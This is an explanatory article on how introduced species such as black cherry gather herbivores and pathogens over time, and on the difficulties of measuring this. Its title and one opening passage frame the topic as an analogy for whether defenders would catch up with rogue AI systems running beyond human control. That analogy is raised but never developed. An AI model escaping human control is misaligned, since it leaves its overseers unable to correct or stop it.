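# How Introduced Species Gather Enemies over Time, and Whether Defenders Would Catch Up with Rogue AI

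## What does it mean for an introduced species to gather enemies?

An introduced species is one that people have carried, on purpose or not, to a region where it did not live before. Many introduced species never establish. Of those that do, a small share multiply and spread widely, and ecologists call these invasive species, or invaders. One old explanation for their success is that they arrive without many of the organisms that fed on them or infected them at home. The Swiss botanist Albert Thellung hinted at this explanation in 1915, and ecologists now call it the enemy release hypothesis. In *Hypothesis Description*, Heger, Jeschke and colleagues collected later definitions of the hypothesis and proposed a replacement: "A reduced pressure by enemies in the non-native range contributes to invasion success." Pressure here includes the number of enemy species, the number of individual enemies,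 and how much harm each does.

An introduced species' release from enemies may not last. Over the decades after it arrives, it usually picks up new ones, a process ecologists call enemy accumulation. It is harder to establish whether those enemies then limit its numbers. A similar question applies to rogue AI, meaning AI systems running beyond anyone's control. If such systems ever existed, would the people, organisations and automated systems working to stop them start behind and then catch up, as native enemies may do with an invader?

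### Black cherry in Europe

The black cherry (*Prunus serotina*) is native to eastern North America. European foresters planted it widely among pines in the twentieth century, and birds spread its seeds into dunes, moors and woods. In the Netherlands it became at least a hundred times more widespread and abundant in the second half of the century, according to *Incorporation of an invasive plant into a native insect herbivore food web* (Schilthuizen, Santos Pimenta and colleagues, 2016).

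In *Soil feedback and pathogen activity in Prunus serotina throughout its native range*, Reinhart, Royo and colleagues (2005) combined laboratory and field experiments and concluded that soil pathogens in the cherry's native range kill enough seedlings to regulate how densely the tree grows. The main suspected pathogens are species of *Pythium*, fungus-like microbes that rot roots. Europe has *Pythium* too, so the cherry did not escape this group of enemies altogether, but the European kinds are less virulent. In the trials reported in *Virulence of soil-borne pathogens and invasion by Prunus serotina* (2010), *Pythium* from American soils caused 80 to 583% more seedling deaths than *Pythium* from European soils, and the most virulent kinds turned up only in the American samples.

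Even in this well-studied case, something besides escape from pathogens helped the seedlings, probably the physical or chemical condition of the soil. In *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004) point to an earlier experiment in which black cherry seedlings grew more than twice as well in soil from the introduced range as in soil from the native range, whether or not the researchers had sterilised the soil.

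Enemy release can explain an invasion only if enemies were limiting the species at home, since a plant gains nothing by losing thirty insects that never limited it. *Enemy escape* (2017), a review of how populations get away from their enemies, treats this as a core assumption, along with the assumption that moving the species frees it from their control.

The advantage can fade because a common, widespread tree is a large supply of food for any enemy that can use it. Schilthuizen and colleagues examined pressed specimens in a Dutch herbarium and found that the share of black cherry leaves with insect damage rose from 18.8% to 40.6% over 170 years. On the bird cherry (*Prunus padus*), the tree's closest native relative there, the share stayed at about 35%. A native leaf beetle that had lived mainly on rowan began to feed on black cherry as well, probably in the early 1990s. Dickie, Allen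 and Waller (2025), in *When the novelty wears off*, cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) which suggests that release in plants may last as little as 50 years.

How long an introduced species stays free of enemies could vary enormously. *Enemy escape* suggests that this release should be short where enemies need only travel to catch up, and longer where they must evolve a new ability. The paper calls this speculative, but extreme cases offer some support. Plants that evolved latex canals, a defence against chewing insects, seem to have kept an advantage for ten million years or more.

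### Kinds of enemy

In this literature, an enemy is any organism that feeds on or infects another, called the host. Herbivores eat plants and predators eat animals. Pathogens, such as fungi, bacteria and viruses, cause disease. Parasites live on or in a host and feed from it, usually without killing it quickly. Parasitoids are mostly wasps and flies whose young grow in or on another insect and kill it.

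Release depends most on how choosy the enemy is. A specialist attacks one host or a few related ones, while a generalist attacks many. The line between them is blurry, and Schilthuizen and colleagues sorted the insects on their cherries along a scale: those that feed on many plant families, on the rose family, on *Prunus*, and on bird cherry alone. Two insects at the narrow end of that scale, a moth and an aphid, are abundant on bird cherry in the Dutch dunes, but the researchers found only one caterpillar of the moth and one colony of the aphid on 150 black cherries.

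The enemies an invader escapes are mostly specialists. The new region is likely to have generalists already, and some can start feeding on a newcomer at once. Dickie and colleagues note that invaders often have fewer kinds of pathogen than they had at home, but that there is little evidence of their having fewer generalist pathogens than the native plants around them.

### Where new enemies come from

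Some of the enemies an invader gathers are old ones from its native range. These co-introduced enemies arrive in the same shipment as the invader (inside plants that show no symptoms, in potting soil, or on insects) or years later. Dickie and colleagues expect them most often where the native and invaded regions are close together or trade heavily. These enemies can fall behind as the invader spreads. In Australia, a lungworm lags behind the cane toad's advancing front, so the toads at the front are free of it for a while.

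Other new enemies already lived in the region and made a host shift, meaning they moved onto a host they had not used before. Myrtle rust, for example, is a fungus that infects South American trees in the myrtle family. When foresters in South America planted eucalypts, most of which are native to Australia, the rust moved onto them and did extensive damage in the plantations.

The remaining newcomers come from third regions, where neither the invader nor its new neighbours evolved. Eucalypts in South African plantations, for example, suffer from *Teratosphaeria destructans*, a fungus from Southeast Asia. In *Are novel and co-xenic associations common*, Schertler, Lenzner and colleagues (2026) call such a pairing "co-xenic" because both partners are foreign to the place where they meet.

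A simple count of the enemies that eucalypts have gained abroad would put all of these together, but only the South American rust is relevant to whether local organisms adapt to a newcomer. The lungworm is evidence about how fast parasites travel, and the South African fungus about trade. Even an attack by a native enemy does not prove adaptation, since a generalist may have been able to eat the newcomer from the day it arrived. Showing adaptation requires some sign that the enemy has changed.

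Many datasets cannot be used to separate the sources of a species' enemies. Schertler and colleagues compiled host records for 1,401 fungal and fungus-like pathogens living outside their native ranges. They could not classify 46% of the pathogen–plant pairings, mostly because nobody knows where the pathogen came from, and found that 53% of the records were new pairings. The study covered foreign pathogens on native plants and on plants from elsewhere, but not native pathogens on introduced plants, so it does not show how often native enemies shift hosts. The terms are also easy to confuse, since Colautti and colleagues use "natural enemies" for those from the invader's home range and "native enemies" for those from the invaded range.

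### Species, damage and population growth

Ecologists measure the gain in enemies in three ways, which often give conflicting results. They can count the enemy species recorded on the invader. They can measure damage to the plants or animals, such as leaf area lost, seeds eaten, or the share of animals infected. Or they can estimate the enemies' effect on population growth, which usually takes an experiment in which researchers remove the enemies. *Enemy escape* describes such an experiment in the native range of nodding thistle, where the population grew more than 2.5 times as fast without the insects that eat its seeds.

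Colautti and colleagues call a shorter list of enemies "enemy reduction" and reserve "release" for cases in which the loss affects the host population. A comparison of black cherry, an invader, with its native relative bird cherry shows why the distinction matters. Schilthuizen and colleagues sampled equal numbers of both trees and found 64 species of plant-eating insect on black cherry and 39 on bird cherry. Insects were about a quarter as dense on black cherry, largely because the two bird cherry specialists were almost absent from it. Leaf damage in the latest herbarium specimens was practically the same on both trees. Which tree fares better therefore depends on the measure, and none of these measures shows whether insects slow the spread of black cherry.

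An introduced species can gather more enemies and suffer more damage from them without its population shrinking. Suppose a weed lives for one year, each plant produces 1,000 seeds, and a meadow has room for 200 plants. Ten years after the weed arrives, two insect species eat 5% of its seeds. A century later, twelve species eat 30%. The number of enemy species and the share of seeds eaten have both risen sixfold, and the 200 plants now drop 140,000 uneaten seeds each autumn instead of 190,000. That is still far more than enough to fill 200 places, so the meadow has 200 plants again the next summer.

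The insects do matter on bare ground at the edge of the invasion. If one uneaten seed in a hundred grows into an adult there, each plant used to leave 9.5 offspring and now leaves 7. The insects therefore slow the weed's spread into new meadows, even though they make no difference in a full one.

The same amount of damage can also harm one species more than another. Chun, van Kleunen and Dawson (2010), in *The role of enemy release, tolerance and resistance in plant invasions*, pooled studies that compared invaders with native species. Invaders suffered no less damage overall, but their performance fell further when enemies were present, which suggests that they tolerated damage less well. Brian and Catford (2023), in *A mechanistic framework of enemy release*, describe the effect of release on an introduced species as the product of enemy impact, enemy diversity and host adaptation. If these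 factors are literally multiplied, even a wide variety of enemies would matter very little if their impact was close to zero. An enemy that multiplies on an invader and then harms its native neighbours (spillover) may even help the invader.

### How ecologists study change over time

Few research projects outlast a career, so ecologists often compare species or sites with different residence times, meaning the number of years since introduction. For example, Chinese tallow tree populations introduced to the United States about 200 years ago suffer more insect damage than those introduced about 100 years ago, according to *Invasive plants reduce functional feeding diversity and trophic interactions of insect herbivores*. In *The great escape*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023) also compared native and introduced ranges and asked whether residence time explained the difference between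 them.

This design is weak because old and new introductions differ in more than age. A species that arrived two centuries ago has usually had more opportunity to spread, and Colautti and colleagues cite plant studies in which range size predicted the number of enemies better than whether the plant was native or introduced. People have also had longer to look for its enemies, so the list of recorded enemies can grow for decades even if the true number doesn't change. Researchers also search native and introduced ranges unevenly. Of 26 randomly chosen studies of parasites in rats, rabbits and mosquitofish, all of them global invaders, only five dealt with the introduced range. Finally, a list covering a whole native continent exaggerates how many enemies the founders lost, since they probably came from a few places and could have carried only the enemies found there.

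Dates are another difficulty. *Global Study of Plant‐Herbivore Interactions Reveals Similar Patterns of Herbivory* measures time from the earliest report of a species in the region, as is usual, but a plant may grow there for years before anyone reports it. Random errors in these dates tend to make a real trend look weaker. The black cherry has the opposite problem, because it reached Europe long before it became common. Counting from its introduction includes a long period when insects had few trees to find.

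Museum specimens avoid some of this because they record damage to one species in one region at known dates, but they are biased because botanists prefer plants with little damage. Kozlov, Sokolova and colleagues (2020), in *Biases in estimation of insect herbivory from herbarium specimens*, had students collect herbarium specimens of 17 woody species near St Petersburg while the researchers sampled the same plants by a method meant to rule out preference. The students' leaves had lost 4.9% of their area to insects, compared with 8.0% for the researchers' leaves. When curators then chose between pairs of specimens, they took the less damaged one 211 times out of 315. Damage in the specimens also did not track damage in the field from one species to the next, so no simple correction will fix the estimates.

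That makes the Dutch cherry series weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on 96 black cherry specimens, and the year of collection accounts for only about 7% of the variation among them. Bird cherry shows no trend, which is some reassurance, because a general change in collectors' habits should have shown up in both trees. *The impact of non-native trees on galling and herbivory* also uses native trees for comparison, with leaves collected in New York City over 131 years.

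Repeated surveys of one invader, at the same sites and by the same method, come closest to watching it gather enemies. They are slow, and short ones can be misleading. *Enemy escape* cites an analysis of insect counts that looked for density dependence, which means that growth slows as a population gets crowded and is a sign that something is regulating it. The analysts found it in 29% of moth species, and in 57% once they dropped series shorter than 20 years. Even then, they could not tell from the counts whether enemies or crowding was responsible. People also fight invaders, so if black cherry declines in a Dutch dune, the cause may be the wardens who cut and poison it.

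Studies using all these designs cover an unrepresentative set of species. Dickie and colleagues observe that most research concerns long-established invaders, so a comparison with native plants today can miss a release from enemies that ended decades ago. Harmless introduced species are also scarce in the data, and Colautti and colleagues found no study that had tested enemy release in them. This gap matters because nearly every introduced species loses some enemies on the way, so the loss can explain success only if successful species lost more enemies or benefited more from losing them. Failed introductions are missing altogether. If enemies wipe out a species in its first decade, no population remains to survey, so the cases in which enemies caught up fastest are the most likely to go unrecorded.

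## How fast does the number of enemy species grow?

European plants that reached North America 400 years ago have about six times as many recorded pathogens there as those that arrived 40 years ago. Even the earlier arrivals have far fewer there than in Europe. Both findings come from *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants’ introduced and native ranges* (Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2010). Together they suggest that a plant takes roughly several centuries, perhaps a thousand years, to regain the number of pathogens it left behind. Ecologists studying other hosts have estimated much shorter times, and some have found that time since arrival makes no difference.

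### European plants in North America

Mitchell and colleagues began with an existing random sample of 473 flowering plants that are native to Europe and now grow wild in the United States. They kept the 124 with complete data, including a date of introduction or, failing that, the year of the first report. For each plant, they had separate European and US totals of the rusts, smuts, powdery mildews and viruses listed on it in databases of published records. The fungi infect leaves, stems and flowers, and most can grow only on a living host. The totals exclude root-rotting microbes such as *Pythium*.

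To correct for uneven searching, the researchers counted how often the literature cited each plant in each region and included that count in every statistical model. This made the models fit better but did not change the conclusions. The count is an imperfect measure of searching, because a plant can be cited often as a medicine or a weed without anyone having checked it for mildew.

Closely related plants often catch the same diseases, so ten thistles may provide less information than ten unrelated plants. The researchers therefore also used a family tree of their plants to test whether close relatives had more similar numbers of pathogens than expected by chance. They found no sign of this in either region.

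The number of pathogens a plant had in the United States depended mainly on how long it had been there, how much of the country it occupied and whether people had farmed it. The number rose nearly sixfold from the newest plants to the oldest, with the other factors held equal, and 21-fold from the smallest range to the largest. Plants with a history of agricultural use had over five times as many pathogens as plants without one. The figures for age and range compare the extremes of this sample, so they don't show that range matters three or four times as much as age. The measure of range is also crude, because the researchers added up the areas of whole states. A plant confined to one corner of Texas counts as occupying all of it.

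Age and range size were unrelated in this sample (correlation 0.003), though they often go together, so range size does not explain the sixfold difference. Farmed plants had ranges 47% larger than the rest, on average, but farm use still mattered after the model accounted for range size.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute all of these effects to contact, since a plant meets more kinds of pathogen if it has been around for longer, grows in more places, or covers whole fields. Luck matters too. The newest arrivals all had few pathogens, but some of the oldest had many and others still had few. The plants' own characteristics explained little in North America but mattered in Europe, where plants that cannot tolerate harsh conditions such as poor soil had 57% more pathogens than plants that can.

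Even the longest-established plants, which had been in North America for up to 403 years, had 60% fewer reported pathogens there than in Europe, where pathogens have had at least 8,000 years to gather on them. The researchers found no sign that plants gained pathogens more slowly over time. Adding a term to their model that let the curve bend did not improve the fit.

### From a sixfold difference to a rate

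A rough calculation from these numbers is only an illustration, because it treats 124 different plants as if they were a single plant seen at different ages.

Suppose that the number of pathogens grows by the same percentage every year. It rises sixfold in the 360 years between year 40 and year 400, so

growth rate = ln 6 ÷ 360 ≈ 0.00498, or about 0.5% a year.

At that rate the number doubles in about 140 years. A plant with 60% fewer pathogens than at home has 40% of its home number, so the number must grow to 2.5 times its current size to make up the difference. This takes ln 2.5 ÷ 0.00498, or about 185 more years.

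If the plant instead gains pathogens at a constant rate, going from 2 in year 40 to 12 in year 400, it gains one every 36 years. In year 400 it is still 18 short of the 30 it has at home, and gaining those would take another 18 × 36 = 648 years.

With percentage growth, the plant catches up about 585 years after it arrived, and with steady gains, after about 1,050. Percentage growth cannot continue indefinitely, since by year 1,000 the plant would have nearly eight times as many pathogens as it has in Europe. The steady version is close to the estimate of the researchers, who suggest that numbers may stop rising on a "roughly millennial scale", based on their own data and a few shorter and longer studies of other hosts.

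One figure in the paper implies a shorter wait. According to the model, the oldest plants had only about a third of the newest plants' release, measured as the share of home pathogens missing. No plant can be missing more than 100% of its home pathogens, so the oldest should be missing at most about a third. Closing a gap of that size would take about 80 more years with percentage growth or about 215 with steady gains. The predicted gap is hard to reconcile with the 60% shortfall in the reported pathogens, so the data give only a rough idea of the date.

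Data from the Pacific island of Moʻorea provide a rough check on the longer estimate. *Invasive plants reduce functional feeding diversity and trophic interactions of insect herbivores* uses the types of feeding and disease marks on 3,000 fallen leaves collected there as a stand-in for species. It reports 77 types on four native plants, 55 on four introduced plants that have not spread aggressively, and 33 on four invasive plants. Three of the four introduced plants in the second group came with Polynesian settlers, who reached the island about a thousand years ago. Two of the invasive plants arrived only in the 1930s.

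The order fits a build-up of enemies over many centuries, but the evidence is weak because each group has only four plants. The paper suggests another explanation, that insects kept the heavily eaten plants from becoming invasive.

### Do introduced plants fill up?

In the 1970s the ecologist Donald Strong argued that introduced plants gather insects quickly and then stop. Strong, McCoy and Rey (1977), in *Time and the Number of Herbivore Species*, compared the insects and other arthropod pests of sugarcane in 51 regions with known planted areas and dates of introduction. Regions with more sugarcane had more pests, but how long the crop had been grown there made no measurable difference. Strong and his colleagues concluded that the number of pests reaches a ceiling set by the planted area within a few hundred years at most.

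Strong had already reached a similar conclusion about cacao. Blaustein, Kuris and Alio (1983), in *Pest and Parasite Species-Richness Problems*, note that the pests of both crops were typically local insects that seemed to have colonized the plant recently.

If these crops do fill up quickly, it may be because farmers plant them densely over large areas, which brings them into contact with local insects much faster than a weed scattered along roadsides. The fivefold effect of farm use in North America fits with this. In *The Biogeography of Herbivorous Arthropods*, McCoy and Rey suggest that the size of the local pool of insects also matters. They compared seven tropical crops and found that Amazonia, sub-Saharan Africa, and southern Asia and Australia had more pests than the planted area would predict, while Europe, western Asia and most of the Americas had fewer.

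Strong also studied British trees and found that introduced trees had as many insect species as native trees with similar ranges, and that the date of introduction made no difference. Blaustein and colleagues reexamined the data and objected to how he had grouped the trees. Some of his native "trees" were whole genera, while the introduced trees were all single species, so the comparison was uneven. For example, he had counted the 18 species of willow as one tree and added their separate ranges together, which gave an area more than three times that of Great Britain.

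When Blaustein and colleagues compared only single species, 10 of the 11 native trees had more insect species than their trend line predicted for an introduced tree with the same range. Sycamore, an introduced maple, had 15 insect species, while the native field maple had 26 in less than half the area. The introduced trees had been in Britain for 300 to 1,900 years, and the researchers concluded that introduced trees need longer than that to gather as many insect species as native ones.

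The comparison included only seven introduced trees, so a few odd cases could have changed the result. But in *The number of species of insects associated with British trees*, Kennedy, Southwood and Grafen also found that how long a kind of tree had been in Britain helped to predict how many insect species it had. They used an updated list of insects on 28 kinds of tree, and allowed for the trees' abundance, height, leaf length and relatedness.

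Blaustein and colleagues accepted Strong's results for crops but denied that they applied to plants in general. Their main counterexample was the Monterey pine. In its native California, where 146 insect species feed on it, it grows on about 8,000 hectares, plus 3,000 hectares of Christmas tree plantations. Foresters in Australia and New Zealand have planted it since the 1860s or 1870s, and by about 1980 Australia had 480,000 hectares of it and New Zealand had 740,000. Together these plantations covered about a hundred times the area in California. They had still stayed relatively free of pests after a century of exposure, so area cannot be the whole explanation.

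Evidence from Germany also suggests that the number of enemy species doesn't level off quickly. In *Species richness of herbivores on exotic host plants increases with time*, Brändle, Kühn and colleagues (2008) counted the species of caterpillars, and of leafhoppers and related sap-suckers, on 103 introduced trees and shrubs. Plants introduced earlier had more species of both. For caterpillars, this held after the researchers accounted for the plants' range size, growth form, distance from their native region and the presence of native relatives. They found some evidence that numbers keep rising for at least a few hundred years, which they contrasted with the pattern in crops.

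### Insects and fish as hosts

Introduced animals gather enemies too, though few studies have measured how long this takes. Ecologists have compared 87 groups of parasitoids that attack introduced plant-eating insects with the groups that attack the same insects in their native range. The insects had fewer kinds of parasitoid in the introduced range, and more of those were generalists. Over the first 150 years after introduction, insects that had been present longer tended to have more parasitoid species, but the relationship was weak.

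Pest control provides an indirect sign that introduced insects gather enemies over time. *Traits across trophic levels interact to influence parasitoid establishment* (Jarrett and Szűcs, 2022) examined 132 parasitoid species released against insect pests in North America between 1985 and 2018. Of these, 71 established and 61 failed, and a parasitoid was more likely to establish if its target had arrived recently. Jarrett and Szűcs had predicted this because a long-established pest has already gathered enemies, which would compete with the new parasitoid, and because it has had time to adapt to its surroundings. The result does not show which explanation is right.

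The gap is wider for parasitic worms in fish. In *Maximum local helminth parasite community richness in British freshwater fish*, Guégan and Kennedy (1993) re-examined an earlier analysis, which had found that the size of a fish's range explained most of the variation in its number of worm species. That analysis counted every worm species ever recorded from each fish in Britain, which tends to give higher numbers for fish that scientists have examined often. Guégan and Kennedy instead used the largest number of worm species found in any one local population. The seven introduced fish species averaged about two worm species, and the 25 native ones about seven. The rainbow trout alone accounted for more than half of the total for the introduced fish.

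Differences in range do not explain this. The introduced goldfish, ide and zander occupy about as much of Britain as two native whitefish that colonised it soon after the last ice age. The whitefish have four and five worm species, while the goldfish and ide have none and the zander has one. In a model that included both time and range, time mattered more.

People brought many of these fish to Britain as eggs, which carry few or no parasites. Some worms also must pass through another animal before they can infect a fish, so they cannot establish where that animal is missing. Both facts help explain why the numbers of parasite species are still so low, even though the first introductions date from around 1200. The study cannot give a rate because it sorted the fish into only three age groups.

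### Why the answers run from decades to millennia

Estimates of how long catching up takes range from 50 years, which Dickie and colleagues cite for how long release in plants may last, to about a thousand years, as suggested by the North American pathogens. They differ partly because researchers define catching up differently.

*Non‐Native Plants Attain Native Levels of Microherbivory Richness With Time* (Schulte, Wahl and Staude, 2025) used a European database of 127,000 pairings between plants and "microherbivores", which are small organisms that live in or on plant tissue, such as leaf miners, gall-formers, mites and disease-causing fungi. For every extra century in Europe, non-woody introduced plants had 25% more microherbivore species and woody ones had 38% more. Both rates are slower than in North America, where a sixfold rise over 360 years works out at about 64% a century. Yet introduced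 plants reached the levels of native plants sooner in Europe, after about 306 years for non-woody plants and 180 for woody ones.

They did so because they had fewer enemies to gain. Schulte and colleagues compared introduced plants with the average native plant in Europe, which has only four to six recorded microherbivores, whereas Mitchell and colleagues compared plants with the same species at home. A plant that had 30 enemies at home can match its new neighbours once it has six, but it still has 24 fewer than it had at home. The remaining gap can be large. *A lack of native congeners may limit colonization of introduced conifers* reports that the Douglas-fir, a North American conifer, gained 87 species of insects and other arthropods in 130 years of extensive planting in Europe, about a third of the 257 known from its native range.

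The starting point also matters. Projecting the European trend back to the year of arrival gives a typical woody plant about three and a half microherbivores, so it needs less than a doubling to match native plants. Some of this initial number is probably an artefact, because the database includes only plants with at least one recorded microherbivore. The main analysis also did not correct for how thoroughly people had searched each plant.

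Specialist enemies usually take longer than generalists to colonise an introduced species. Blaustein and colleagues report that an introduced hawthorn in Oregon had about as many insect species after a century as its native relative, but two specialised gall midges lived almost entirely on the native tree. In Europe, the microherbivores on widespread introduced woody plants use 29 host species on average, compared with 12 for those on native woody plants.

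A mixture of fast and slow enemies could make the number of enemies on a plant appear to level off in one study and not in another. Suppose 20 local generalists can eat a shrub, half of those still missing find it every 40 years, and it also gains one specialist every 25 years. After one century it has about 20 enemies, and the second century adds only seven more. An ecologist who looked at the first 200 years would see the numbers levelling off. After that, the shrub gains about four enemies a century with no sign of a limit, and by year 400 it has 36.

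If real plants behaved like this, specialists should make up a growing share of their enemies over time, but there is little sign of that so far. Schulte and colleagues found no clear shift towards specialists on older introductions, and the mix of generalist and specialist parasitoids on introduced insects did not change over 150 years. Specialists may arrive too slowly for the change to show within a few centuries.

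A plant can gain enemies faster if it spreads over a larger area. Among the woody plants in the European study, a tenfold larger range went with about twice as many microherbivores, the same difference as 220 extra years since introduction. Range size alone accounted for 11% of the variation between introduced plants, and time for 3.5%. An invader can expand its range tenfold in a few decades, as black cherry did in the Netherlands, so in that time it could gain as many enemies as a rare plant gains in two centuries. Some of the effect may come from scientists examining common plants more often, but it persisted when Schulte and colleagues looked only at Germany, where botanists have searched more evenly.

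A larger region also has more enemies to record. The British tree data list one insect species on the black locust, a North American tree. Across Europe, where the tree has grown for more than 300 years, it hosts over 100 species of microherbivore, according to the German research centre iDiv. The European count also includes mites and fungi, so the two counts differ in more than the area they cover.

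Finally, the pace depends on whether researchers count enemies that people bring in. *Temporary enemy release* (Duncan, Sikes and colleagues, 2014) used more than 13,000 records to estimate how fast foreign fungi have reached introduced plants in New Zealand. Because people have searched harder over time, the researchers modelled the rates of arrival and discovery separately. They estimated that about 3 new species a year were arriving in 1900 and about 20 a year in 2010. For fungi that cause disease, the estimated rate rose from 2.5 to 11 a year.

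These totals cover more than a thousand host plants, which gained fungi at very different rates. Among the 59 with the longest lists of fungi, some had gained one species every 20 years and others more than one a year. The acceleration also makes residence time a less reliable guide to a plant's exposure to foreign fungi. A plant that reached New Zealand in 1990 encountered them at a much faster rate in its first decades than one that arrived in 1890. Comparing old and new plants today may therefore understate how quickly the new ones will gather enemies.

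None of the New Zealand fungi are native, but Mitchell and colleagues' North American figures include both native and foreign pathogens. *The fate of introduced plants* (Mitchell and Pulley, 2008), an earlier analysis of 226 plants from Europe and the Mediterranean, counted the two groups separately. The number of pathogens that had followed the plants to North America rose strongly with both residence time and range, while the number already living there rose strongly with range but only weakly with residence time. Old enemies arriving late therefore probably explain a good deal of the sixfold difference, and the number of local pathogens seems to depend more on how much of the continent a plant covers than on how long it has been there.

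## Does the damage done by enemies also rise with time?

Some introduced plants suffer more damage from their enemies the longer they have been in a region, but this trend is much less consistent than the rise in the number of enemy species. In several studies, researchers found that plants introduced earlier had more damage or were harmed more by soil organisms. In others, including the largest survey of leaf damage, they found no trend. Nearly all the evidence comes from plants, and most of it concerns leaves, which are easy to examine.

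### Leaf damage on older and newer introductions

Hawkes (2007), in *Are invaders moving targets?*, pooled published studies that compared introduced plants with the same species at home or with native relatives. Release from herbivores and pathogens declined with time since introduction. The trend was curved, which Hawkes read as a sign of rapid evolution that later slowed. Xirocostas and colleagues report that, in Hawkes's data, release was greater in plants introduced less than 50 years earlier than in those established for 50 to 200 years, and the older group suffered about as much herbivory as the same species did at home.

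Hawkes also grew native and introduced species of *Senecio*, the ragworts and groundsels, in a common garden, where the plants shared the same soil, weather and local enemies. Aphids and pathogens attacked the introduced species less. This advantage varied more from year to year in species that had been in Britain for over 300 years than in recent arrivals, so an old introduction might seem to have escaped its enemies one summer but not the next.

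In a larger garden experiment in Michigan, described in *The Role of Biotic Interactions in Biological Invasions*, Schultheis (2015) planted seedlings of 61 species in an old field: 25 native species, 25 introduced species that had not become invasive, and 11 invaders. Over three years, Schultheis estimated how much leaf area insects had removed and how much of each plant deer, rabbits and other mammals had browsed. Among the non-invasive introduced species, those that had been in Michigan longer lost more leaf area to insects. Invaders showed no such trend, although they tended to have the most insect damage overall. Six of the ten species with the most insect damage were invaders, and only one was native. Mammals, if anything, browsed the older introductions less (P = 0.06).

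All the species grew at the same density, so the ones that arrived earlier did not attract more insects by being more common in the plots. But they also tended to have spread to more counties (correlation 0.70), so the experiment cannot show whether damage depends on how long a species has been in the region or on how widely it has spread.

Schultheis then used fences, insecticide and fungicide to test whether keeping enemies away helped the plants. Invaders that had been in Michigan for at least 120 years grew larger behind fences and tended to produce more flowers, while more recent invaders did not benefit. Insecticide made no measurable difference to growth or flowering, however long the plants had been there.

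Insects ate more of some older introductions without measurably harming them, while mammals held back the oldest invaders without browsing older plants more heavily. The damage figures alone would have suggested that insects, not mammals, were limiting the older plants. The fencing result needs replicating, though, because only 10 of the 50 species were invaders. Fences also helped the invasive legumes in particular, so the older invaders' plant families may explain part of the result.

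The Dutch black cherry specimens and the American populations of Chinese tallow tree described earlier are also consistent with damage rising over time. Ivison and colleagues (2023) used herbarium specimens from Norway to test enemy release across time and space, and *Global Study of Plant‐Herbivore Interactions Reveals Similar Patterns of Herbivory* cites their work as evidence that native herbivores adapt rapidly to introduced plants. Collectors prefer undamaged leaves, which can bias any record of damage based on herbarium specimens.

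### Effects of soil organisms

A plant changes the community of fungi, bacteria and small animals in the soil around its roots, which affects how well later plants of its species grow there. Ecologists call this plant–soil feedback. It is negative if the species grows worse in soil it has already occupied, usually because pathogens have built up, and positive if it grows better, often because helpful fungi have accumulated. Researchers typically measure it by comparing the plant's growth in soil its own species has occupied with its growth in sterilised soil.

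*Negative soil feedbacks accumulate over time for non-native plant species* (Diez, Dickie and colleagues, 2010) found that soil feedback in New Zealand was more negative for introduced plants that had established longer ago. It was also more negative for those that had spread more widely, but less negative for those that were more abundant where they grew.

Scarcer species had worse soil feedback, as one would expect if harmful soil organisms keep some species scarce. If pathogens simply built up wherever a plant was dense, the most abundant species should have had the worst feedback. Diez and colleagues suggest that these organisms can regulate introduced plants locally. This goes further than most of the evidence on leaf damage, which shows no link to abundance. The result is still a correlation across species, and a plant could be scarce for other reasons.

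A study of a single invader in Ontario found no such build-up. Dog-strangling vine (*Vincetoxicum rossicum*) is a European plant that has spread through parts of eastern North America, and it has declined in some places. *Temporal dynamics of plant-soil feedback and root-associated fungal communities over 100 years* (2016) used soil from five sites that the vine had invaded about 100 years earlier, five invaded 50 to 60 years earlier, five invaded less than 12 years earlier, and five it had not reached. The researchers grew the vine in all these soils in a glasshouse and sequenced DNA from its roots to identify the fungi there.

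Soil organisms helped the vine grow by a similar amount whatever the age of the invasion. The researchers had expected it to do worse in soil from older invasions. The roots contained many known plant pathogens, but the number of kinds and their abundance were no higher at older sites.

A feedback experiment measures only the net effect of everything in the soil, so pathogens could build up for a century without slowing a plant's growth if helpful fungi increased as well. The DNA results make such a hidden build-up unlikely here. With only five sites in each age group, the sequencing could have missed a modest build-up, but it showed no sign of the large one that would be needed to explain the vine's local declines.

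The New Zealand and Ontario results can both be right, since a trend across many species can have exceptions. Dog-strangling vine is also a highly successful invader, and researchers may have chosen to study it for that reason. In Michigan, too, insect damage rose only on the introduced plants that had not become invasive.

### Surveys that found no trend

Xirocostas and colleagues measured leaf damage on 16 European herbs at five sites in Europe and seven in Australia, where all 16 are introduced. One observer, trained to judge damage by eye, made all 11,600 estimates. Plants in Europe had 6.55 times as much damage as plants of the same species in Australia. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to 14 times, but measured damage was higher in Europe for all 16 species.

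The researchers then tested whether release was weaker in species that had been in Australia longer and found no significant relationship (p = 0.13). If time made no difference, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong in about 13% of samples.

This result is weak evidence that time has no effect. The reported statistics imply a correlation with a magnitude of roughly 0.4 between residence time and enemy release. If the true correlation were that large, a study of 16 species would detect it only about a third of the time. Xirocostas and colleagues point out that their sample was large enough to show that species introduced earlier had larger ranges in Australia. But that correlation was stronger, at about 0.6, so detecting it does not show that the sample was large enough to detect a weaker one. They also note that an earlier study by Carpenter and Cappuccino, of 35 species,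 found no effect of time on herbivory.

The *Global Study* is much larger. Researchers in 34 countries used the same method to survey 616 native and 172 introduced plant populations, covering 504 species, and usually examined 60 plants in each population. Average damage was 5% on both native and invasive plants, and 6% on introduced plants that were not invasive. The survey did detect other patterns, such as a fall in average damage from 13% at the equator to 2% at a latitude of 70 degrees.

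The paper also reports no difference in damage by date of introduction, but the numbers printed for this result are inconsistent. The estimated effect of the year of introduction on average damage is −3.15, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model) from −5.95 to −0.60. The interval excludes zero, and the negative estimate would mean that later arrivals had less damage, which contradicts the reported lack of difference. Yet the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data support an effect and no effect, is 0.01, or about 100 to 1 in favour of no effect. An estimate and interval like these should have given a Bayes factor well above 1.

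The most likely explanation is a misprint. The next result, for how unevenly damage was spread among the plants in a population, has an estimate of 1.76 but an interval from −0.01 to 0, which does not contain it. The −3.15 may be the model's baseline, printed where the trend should be. On the log-odds scale that such models normally use, −3.15 corresponds to damage of about 4%, close to the average in the survey. It would be absurd as a yearly trend, because the odds of damage would fall by a factor of 23 with each later year of arrival.

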